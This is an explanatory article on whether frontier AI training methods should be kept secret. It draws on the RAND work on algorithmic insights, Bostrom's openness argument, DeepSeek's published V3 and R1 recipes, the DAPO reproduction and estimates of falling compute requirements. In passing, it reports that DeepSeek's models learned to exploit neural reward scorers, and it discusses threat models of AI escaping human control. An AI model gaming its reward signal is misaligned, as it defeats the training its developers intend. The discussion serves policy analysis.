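# The spread of frontier AI training methods to less cautious developers and states

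## What a training method is, and why its spread might be dangerous

A training method is the know-how for producing an AI model: the architecture (the layout of the network), the preparation of the data, the training algorithm, the settings, and the order of the steps. People in the field also call it a recipe. In the 2010s the leading AI companies published much of their know-how. Some researchers now argue that frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable models of their time, should keep their methods secret. They say that publishing a method lets more companies and governments build dangerous systems, and that each new builder adds another chance of a fatal mistake. Others think secrecy would do more harm than it prevents.

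### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a network of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

The first stage, pre-training, uses an enormous body of text split into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training compute and is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of gpt-oss-120B,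 whose weights OpenAI released publicly in 2025, at about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

A very large run costs too much to repeat until it works, so developers experiment on small models and extrapolate. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained a series of small models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and fitted the curve $L(C) = aC^b + c$ to the results. Here $L$ is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text), $C$ is the training compute, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants, where $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fixed the curve shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and it accurately predicted the model's final loss. A training method includes knowledge of which settings behave this predictably as a model grows, just as it includes the architecture.

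A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Post-training gives it further skills and shapes its behaviour. Developers typically train it first on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, some procedure gives the answer a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict what people prefer. OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4, with an additional reward signal for safety, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF.

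That finding is a poor guide to later models. Developers have since extended training by reward to tasks with checkable results, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and the algorithm reinforces the ones that succeed. Models trained this way tend to write out long chains of working before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent gains in capability, in addition to those from larger models, to techniques that let a system use more computing power on such intermediate steps. A current recipe therefore contains more than one from 2023, and more of its important parts come after pre-training.

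### Access, weights and method

Three things can spread from a developer to the rest of the world: access to a running model, the model's weights, and the method used to train it.

A customer with access sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer can log the requests, refuse some of them, and close the account. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it for other purposes, without the developer's permission and without knowing how the developer trained it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer has published the training method.

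Academic AI researchers used to release a model's weights and training method together. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, describes this custom. Researchers write a paper about what they changed and how well it worked, and they put the training code online so that others can repeat the experiment. They often upload the trained model as well, since the best description of a model is the model itself. OpenAI departed from this custom twice. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller versions to larger ones, and outsiders eventually replicated the model. It kept GPT-3's weights private and offered access through an interface.

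*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, draws the most careful contrast between weights and methods. It studies algorithmic insights, which are single techniques or pieces of design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. The term is a little broader than "training method" because it also covers tricks for running a finished model. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can use the model at once without doing any research, whereas someone who steals an insight gets no model but can apply the insight to every model they train from then on.

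RLHF is their example. Someone who had obtained its core techniques before publication would have had nothing to deploy immediately, but could have made any language model they trained far more usable, and would have kept that advantage from one generation to the next. However, only an actor with the compute, data and engineers to carry out a training method can use it. An actor without them could still sell the method to someone better equipped.

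Methods are also harder to protect than model weights. A company can keep the weights file on a few guarded servers, but a training recipe may exist as code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who developed it. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop thought the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, could have leaked that way at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

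Publication is therefore only one way that training methods, or the capabilities they produce, can spread. Staff change employers, and intruders steal files. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation, and so acquire some of the capability without learning the method. Even a technical explanation to a colleague can legally count as an export, because US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export").

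### The argument in five steps

Opponents of publication are concerned about followers, meaning companies or states that reach a capability level after a frontier developer does. They fear a catastrophic failure, which is an accident or misuse that kills very many people or permanently removes AI systems from human control.

1. Publishing a training method lets other developers use it.
2. Those developers would not soon have obtained the method in some other way.
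3. At least some of them can afford to run it.
4. Some of those who can afford it will take less care than the developer that published it.
5. The more developers there are who could make a fatal error, the higher the total risk that one of them does.

If all five claims are true, publication increases the total risk of catastrophic failure. Each claim needs its own evidence, and someone who accepts four of them can still reject the conclusion.

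Several of these claims are matters of degree, including the claim that followers would not soon have got the method anyway. If a rival would have found the same technique within a month, publication saved that rival at most a month. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some innovations to confer an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

Whether an actor can afford to use a training method depends on the method. Instructions for pre-training a frontier model are of little use to anyone without thousands of specialised chips. Post-training techniques usually cost much less, and the RAND researchers warn that small teams or even individuals could apply them to base models (models that have only been pre-trained) that are already public. Actors can also afford more over time as algorithmic efficiency rises, meaning that a given capability level needs less training compute.

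The danger does not depend entirely on newcomers being less careful. A newcomer as careful as the original developer still adds some chance of disaster, unless its system would fail only in cases where the existing systems also fail. Carelessness increases that added chance.

The five steps give a reason to expect harm from publication, but they leave out the ways publication reduces risk, such as by letting outsiders find flaws. One would still have to weigh the harm against the benefits.

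### Who makes the argument, and who disputes it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early academic version of this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), and he knew of no previous academic work directly on the question. He reasoned that if all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in their computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the frontier. If making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of it functions, a developer with a long lead can do that work and stay ahead. In a tight race, a team that stops to do it may lose the lead to a less careful one, and a large enough pool of competitors probably includes at least one team willing to go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises with any safety measure that reduces performance. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred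 times slower than an unsafe one.

This argument differs somewhat from the five steps, in which newcomers add risk through their own mistakes. In Bostrom's argument, newcomers also put pressure on developers who would otherwise have been careful, so publication could raise the risk even if the newcomers themselves never built anything catastrophic.

Carlsmith (2022) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that even if many developers are cautious enough, some plausibly will not be. This concern is central to the policy work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers human extinction the default outcome of building superhuman AI soon. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that proliferation makes a loss of control more likely because it increases the number of actors capable of frontier development,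 all of whom would have to agree to any pause. They name the theft of weights or algorithms as one cause of proliferation.

Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, guess that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They want an international agreement to stop the research itself, because they think better algorithms would keep improving capabilities even if governments limited the chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the same premise. Accepting the five steps does not commit anyone to such a ban, since a developer can keep a method private while continuing to work on it.

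Bostrom raised many of the objections himself and called his conclusions tentative. One objection is that if the dangerous kind of AI is still far off, whatever a developer publishes today would have spread widely by then anyway, so early openness may do little harm. Another is that people can fool themselves more easily about whether their system is safe than about whether it is capable, because they test capability all the time. Outside critics, who need access to the work, may therefore help safety more than capability.

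A further objection is political. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, observed that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, and that many people justifiably feared leaving advanced AI, and the choice of its values, to a small group. Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, gave that fear as a reason for openness in 2015, saying that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". On this view several strong developers check one another, which contradicts the claim that more developers mean more risk. Bostrom was unconvinced, pointing out that open development makes it easier for different labs to build on the same code and algorithms, so their systems may share the same flaw. He added that having many AI systems does not guarantee that they stay under human control.

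Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in technologies that protect against attack instead of trying to hold AI back. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be enough, because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to build than to defend against. The RAND researchers take no side on whether it is better to spread broadly useful insights or to control them. They consider the question highly contested and think the answer may change as AI systems gain new abilities.

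### GPT-4 and the motives for secrecy

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Six years later, OpenAI published the GPT-4 report and left out most of the method. The report describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, and then trained with RLHF. It omits the model's size and further details of the architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. It also said it planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those two considerations against the scientific value of transparency.

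The two reasons recommend the same behaviour, so the behaviour cannot reveal which of them carried the weight. Commerce alone would explain a great deal. A company that spends heavily on research earns less from it if rivals can copy the results for nothing, which is the ordinary economic case for trade secrets, and Bostrom sets it out without any reference to safety. (There is a commercial pull the other way too. Good researchers like to publish, and a secretive employer may find it harder to hire them.)

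The safety argument for keeping a training method secret can be right even if the company making it also profits from secrecy. Whether publication would help careless developers reach the frontier depends on facts about those developers, not on the company's motives. The profit does make the company's claims harder to trust, because it gives the company a reason to call a method dangerous whether or not it is, and outsiders who have not seen the method cannot easily check.

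## DeepSeek's published recipes and how quickly others reproduced them

The case against publishing training methods begins with the claim that other developers can use them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave outsiders an unusually good chance to test this. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, described how the company trained its language model V3. A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explained how the company had turned V3's base model into R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also released the weights of both models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, slightly above the 79.2% scored by OpenAI's o1, whose training method was secret.

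DeepSeek later expanded the R1 paper and published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* in September 2025. Its supplement gives costs, settings and data counts that the original lacked, so teams trying to reproduce R1 in early 2025 had to work without them.

### How V3 saves computing power

V3 is a "mixture of experts", so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights to process each token, whereas an ordinary transformer uses all of its weights. Most of V3's 61 layers each contain 257 small sub-networks, called experts. Within a layer, the same expert processes every token, and a routing function scores the other 256 for each token and selects the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up the outputs of all nine.

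Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training needed about $6 \times 37\times10^{9} \times 14.8\times10^{12} \approx 3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP. A model of the same size that used all its weights for every token would have needed eighteen times as much, though it would probably also have learned more from each token.

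In a mixture-of-experts model, the routing function tends to send too much work to a few experts, which leaves the others undertrained and the chips that hold them idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relies mainly on a method simple enough that it could leak in conversation. It adds a small correction to each expert's score when choosing the eight experts to use, and leaves the correction out when weighting their outputs. After each training step, the software lowers the correction by a fixed amount for every overloaded expert and raises it by the same amount for every underloaded one. The amount was 0.001 for most of the run.

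V3 also needs less memory when it runs. To produce a token, a transformer uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, and it stores them to avoid recomputing them. With V3's dimensions (128 attention heads of 128 numbers each), an ordinary design would store $2 \times 128 \times 128 = 32{,}768$ numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, plus 64 that carry information about position, and rebuilds the keys and values from those, which reduces storage by about 98%. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which describes running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's hardware, reports a reduction of up to 93.3%, presumably compared with a model that already used less memory than the ordinary design. More efficient generation also helps training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a huge number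 of answers.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which can in theory double their speed compared with the usual 16-bit format. But 8 bits cover a narrow range of values, so if a whole table of numbers shares one scale, a single unusually large number can cause the small ones to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek therefore gives separate scales to small groups of numbers, using runs of 128 for the signals passing through the network and blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights. Its engineers also found that their chip, Nvidia's H800, kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which produced errors of nearly 2% in one test. So their program moves the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 elements. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

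A rival who reads this learns the technique and that it works on a very large model, which DeepSeek claims nobody had shown before. Such confirmations, like negative results, let even a rival who would have thought of the technique anyway skip some experiments.

DeepSeek was similarly open about the settings. It published the learning rate at every point of the run, the batch size (which rose from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences) and the dimensions of each component. It disclosed much less about the data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that the 14.8 trillion tokens cover more languages than the previous model's did and contain a larger share of mathematics and programming, but it names no sources. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* adds that the data came only from web pages and e-books, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The company denies deliberately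 adding synthetic data, which is relevant to the allegations that it distilled American models.

### What the 5.6 million dollars paid for

V3 became famous for its price. DeepSeek obtained the figure by multiplying the hours its chips spent on the training run by an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, and it did the same for R1. (R1-Zero, in the table, is an experimental model that DeepSeek trained on the way to R1.)

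| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | 5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| **V3, total** | **2,788,000** | **5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 202,000 |
| Data for R1's supervised training | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | 82,000 |
| **R1, total** | **147,000** | **294,000** |

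DeepSeek states that the V3 total excludes its earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries, since it is only chip-hours times rent. The R1 total excludes the cost of V3's base model and DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion weights. The V3 rows omit the cost of training the R1-series model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

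People often cite the number without mentioning these exclusions. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, gives V3's cost as about 5.5 million dollars in its summary of the model and mentions none of the exclusions.

The cost figure for V3 excludes the experiments DeepSeek ran to find the recipe, so it understates what a model like V3 costs to invent. For studying how methods spread, though, it may be more useful than the full cost, because a developer who can read the recipe does not have to repeat most of those experiments. That developer would still need suitable data, working software, and engineers able to keep 2,048 chips running for almost two months, which is how long V3's pre-training took.

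### The algorithm behind R1

DeepSeek trained R1 to reason through reinforcement learning with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It had published GRPO nearly a year before R1, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the algorithm raised a small model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers. A program gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then computes the "advantage" of each answer, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

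$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other answers in its group are correct. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer therefore has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong answer has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If three answers were correct and one wrong, each correct answer would get only $+0.58$ and the wrong one $-1.73$.

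GRPO adjusts the weights to make answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. It does this by maximising

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over questions and $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clip function holds $\rho_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Once a good answer has become $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely, the algorithm gains nothing by pushing it further in the same step, which keeps one lucky group from changing the model too much. $D_i$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

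The standard algorithm before GRPO, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network to estimate how well an answer is going while the model is still writing it. That network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO replaces it with the group average, so a developer keeps two copies of the model in memory instead of three, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In DeepSeek's comparison on a model with 16 billion weights, PPO did much worse than GRPO with default settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage is largely that it needs less memory and less tuning, which matters a good deal to a follower with fewer chips and less experience.

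### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to V3's base model, without showing it any examples of good reasoning, and called the result R1-Zero. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the reasoning because its researchers had found that models learn to exploit such networks. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over the course of training, its answers grew much longer and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question.

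R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within the same chain of reasoning. To make a model people would want to use, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model and trained it in four stages.

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and a language model rewrite them in a more natural style, and trained the base model to imitate them. The model followed instructions better than R1-Zero, but its AIME score was only 59.0%.
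2. It applied GRPO again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The score recovered to 74.0%.
3. It had this model write many solutions, kept the correct ones, and combined about 600,000 of them with about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. Training on this collection brought the score to 78.1%.
4. It ran a last round of GRPO with additional rewards from two networks, one trained on judgements of helpfulness and one on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used these networks only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them. The finished R1 scored 79.8%.

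R1 scored less than two points above R1-Zero on AIME, but its four training stages brought much larger gains on other tests. R1-Zero won 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which estimates what users prefer, and R1 won 87.6%. The rating on problems from the programming site Codeforces rose from 1,444 to 2,029. In mathematics, however, nearly all of the gain came from the simplest part of the recipe, GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward on a strong base model, which was also the easiest part for others to try.

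### A reproduction in two months

One successful attempt came from a team at ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. *DAPO* (17 March 2025), published about two months after R1's release, describes how they applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek's own run of its R1-Zero method on the same base model had scored 47% on AIME 2024, but the team's first run, with plain GRPO, reached 30%. They mention that other groups had similar trouble, and they suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of the R1 paper.

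They then worked out what was missing. The table shows the score as they added each change to the ones before it.

| Change | Problem it addressed | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning earned a penalty for being too long | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | The answers became nearly identical | 38 |
| Penalise excess length gradually | A sudden penalty gave a misleading signal | 41 |
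| Weight all tokens equally | Each token in a long answer counted for less | 42 |
| Replace questions that the model always or never solves | Such questions teach it nothing | 50 |

Clipping is a small detail that can have a large effect. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the algorithm can raise a token's probability by at most a fifth in one step. That limit hardly affects a token with a probability of 0.9, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The model therefore reinforces what it already tends to write and stops trying alternatives. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one unchanged.

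DeepSeek had come across the same problem. In its expanded paper, the company reports an $\varepsilon$ of 10 for R1's first round of GRPO, warns that a low value hurts performance, and credits one of its researchers with the idea of a large clipping limit. The ByteDance team appears to have rediscovered a milder version of a fix that DeepSeek already knew but had not at first disclosed.

For the last change in the table, the team discarded questions whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong, and drew new ones until each batch was full. In such a group every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. Groups with all right answers become more common as the model improves. This change produced the largest single gain, eight points, though each gain depends partly on the changes made before it.

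The final score of 50% beat DeepSeek's 47% with half as many training steps. That difference is small, equal to about one of the 30 AIME problems set each year. The gap between 30% and 47% is much larger, and it better shows how much the details DeepSeek left unpublished held back its imitators. A capable team closed that gap in about two months.

The team also released its training code and a set of 17,000 mathematics questions. Anyone who started after March 2025 therefore had a better recipe than the one DeepSeek had published in January. This makes it harder to keep part of a published method secret, because outsiders who fill the gaps may publish what they find.

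The result is limited evidence about the frontier. ByteDance is a large technology company, so its success shows little about what a small group could do. The team trained only on mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and its model had about a twentieth as many weights as R1. The team repeated only the R1-Zero stage, which had cost DeepSeek about $202,000 on its much larger model. It started from another developer's base model and so skipped pre-training, which had cost DeepSeek over $5 million.

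### What this training adds to a model

The choice of base model matters more if reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already has, as some researchers argued in 2025. On this view, a base model can already solve many hard problems given enough attempts, and training makes it find the solution on the first try.

DeepSeek partly agrees. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that base models already hold "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power unlock it. The paper adds that V3's base model was pre-trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

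GRPO's arithmetic supports part of this view. A model trained with GRPO learns to solve a problem only if at least one answer in the group is correct. If the chance of solving it in one attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. When $p$ is 15.6%, the base model's average score on AIME, this is 93%. When $p$ is 1%, it is 15%, and when $p$ is 0.1%, it is under 2%. A weak base model would therefore spend nearly all of its training on groups with no correct answer to learn from.

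But $p$ changes during training. As a model gets better at moderately hard problems, it may occasionally solve harder ones, which then provide a signal too. Over thousands of steps, this could take a model well beyond what its base could do in any realistic number of attempts. R1-Zero did improve most on the hardest problems. Its accuracy on the top difficulty level of MATH rose from about 55% to about 90%, while its accuracy on easier levels soon levelled off at 90 to 95%. Words such as "wait" and "mistake", which often appear when the model checks its work, became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000.

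Neither observation settles the matter. A base model that solves 55% of the hardest problems on one attempt might solve 90% of them given several. The change in wording could be a habit from pre-training data that happened to help. A low starting score also doesn't prove that an ability was missing. The base model in the ByteDance experiment began near 0% on AIME, but base models often continue the text of a question instead of answering it, and a checker marks that as a failure even if the model can solve the problem.

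The distinction may matter little to users, including those who want to misuse a model. A model that solves a problem four times out of five is far more useful than one that solves it once in six, even if it learned nothing new in training.

The distinction matters more for deciding what to keep secret. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the base model already has, a published recipe helps followers only as much as their base model allows, and releasing strong base weights spreads capability more than publishing the recipe does. If reinforcement learning builds new abilities, a good recipe can partly make up for a weaker base model. The reproduction on Qwen2.5-32B fits either explanation, since the team had both a recipe and a capable base model.

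### DeepSeek's disclosures in 2026

GRPO remained in use both at DeepSeek and elsewhere. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, is work from outside DeepSeek that uses GRPO with the same right-or-wrong reward as in the worked example. DeepSeek still relied on GRPO when it released its V4 models. According to DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), these models are three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests.

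V4 comes in two sizes. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them on each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three times as much as V3's. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 284 billion weights and uses 13 billion per token.

DeepSeek continued to publish its architecture in detail. V4 compresses the stored keys and values again, this time by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers compress moderately and use only a selection of the merged entries, while others compress more heavily and use them all. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the memory for keys and values that V3.2, an earlier DeepSeek model, would need.

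DeepSeek also published a way to stabilize the connections that carry information from layer to layer. Researchers had already proposed splitting these connections into several parallel streams that the model mixes at each layer, but DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. It fixed this by requiring that the mixing table contain no negative numbers and that every row and column add up to one, which prevents signals from growing as they pass through the network. DeepSeek published the equations and the number of rounds (20) that its program takes to bring the table into this form. A developer who knew only the original idea would have had to find the fix independently, as the ByteDance team did with clipping.

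DeepSeek has changed its post-training method since R1. It now trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, first on examples and then with GRPO. It then trains a single model to combine the specialists' abilities. That model writes its own answers, and the training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists.

DeepSeek took several of V4's techniques from other people's publications, including Muon, the algorithm that updates the weights during pre-training, and this way of merging specialists. Publication has therefore helped DeepSeek itself catch up, as well as helping others copy its methods.

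DeepSeek discloses less about its data and costs. The introduction to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* includes the cost table that made V3 famous, but the introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* gives no training cost. The V4 report's section on how DeepSeek built the pre-training data is less than a page long, while the new attention design gets about five pages. Another developer can download V4's weights and copy much of its architecture, but would have to assemble comparable training text largely without DeepSeek's help.

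## How falling compute requirements widen who can use a published method

Reaching a given level of AI capability gets cheaper every year, so more people can afford to use a published method even if nobody's budget grows. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing power to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that.

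*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collects these examples and presents a simple model of their consequences.

### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, a developer spends $i$ dollars on computing power for training. The price performance of the hardware, $f_h$, determines how many operations $b$ the money buys. Algorithmic efficiency, $f_a$, determines how good a model those operations produce:

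$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b) = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

Here $p$ is performance, measured directly, for example by the loss on a set of test texts. Chips get cheaper and methods get better each year, so the same investment $i$ yields a higher $p$.

As compute requirements fall, more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The developers with the most money benefit from this too, so they stay ahead.

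Suppose a model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a level that nobody can reach at first. After one round of improvements, a company with a very large budget trains such a model. After another round, a smaller company can do it, and eventually an individual can. By then, the large company's models perform far above that level.

The basic model assumes that every improvement benefits everyone equally. This is roughly true of cheaper chips, for anyone able to buy them, but better algorithms help only those who know them. If the leading developers keep their methods secret, a follower's $f_h$ still rises as chips get cheaper, but its $f_a$ rises only through its own research, other people's publications and occasional leaks. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that leading developers were already withholding their methods, citing GPT-4 as an example.

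### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread in the same order. If designing a biological weapon or escaping human control takes a very capable general model, the developers with the most computing power will build one first and others will follow. In the meantime, the leaders can test the model, warn governments and build defences. Publishing the method shortens their lead over any follower who could not soon have worked it out alone.

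The leaders may not use the time well. Performance rises smoothly overall, but some capabilities appear quite suddenly, as three-digit addition did in language models. A developer that hasn't tested for a capability may learn of it only after the model is widely available.

The order has exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed only about $10^{20}$ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed in the same year. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could help in developing bioweapons, and a fairly small group could be the first to train one.

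Having the best model does not always help with defence. A company with the best model for finding software flaws might repair them before others find them with weaker models. But a very good protein model may not lead to a cure for a poison designed with a slightly worse one. A lead can also disappear once performance on a task nears its maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra computing power has improved them very little since then, so anyone can match the best programs.

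The hardest case is a model that nobody can control. A developer that recognises this and decides not to deploy the model only delays the problem, because the cost of building a similar one keeps falling until a less perceptive developer can afford it.

### How fast the requirement falls

The leaders' head start depends on how quickly the required compute falls. Published estimates range from a factor of about 3 per year to a factor of about 60.

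The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a standard formula for a language model's loss,

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the loss that no amount of either removes, and the other letters are constants. They treated better methods as if they made the model larger and the dataset longer, by factors that grow exponentially from year to year, and looked for the growth rates that best fit the data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises the result: across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to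 3.

This estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before reasoning models arrived. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. One critic, Parker Whitfill, has argued that this could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports the objection and calls it potentially devastating, although its author worked on the original paper. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in the field.)

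Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, brought in newer models. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, based on scores from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ is its training compute, $k$ is the gain from extra compute when the method stays the same, and $b$ is the quality of the method. They estimated $k$ from three families of Llama, Meta's open-weight models, because the models in each family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed $C$ therefore falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ a year.

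Because $k$ is the denominator of an exponent, a small change in it can change the result a lot. With the same rise in $b$, the second Llama family's value of 0.20 gives a factor of 4.4, and Llama 3.1's value of 0.12 gives a factor of 12. Including the uncertainty in $b$ widens the range to between 1 and 50. These values of $k$ come from only twelve models, all from one company. When Ho and colleagues instead estimated $k$ from every model with known training compute, they got a factor of about 3, though they expected this approach to give too low a figure.

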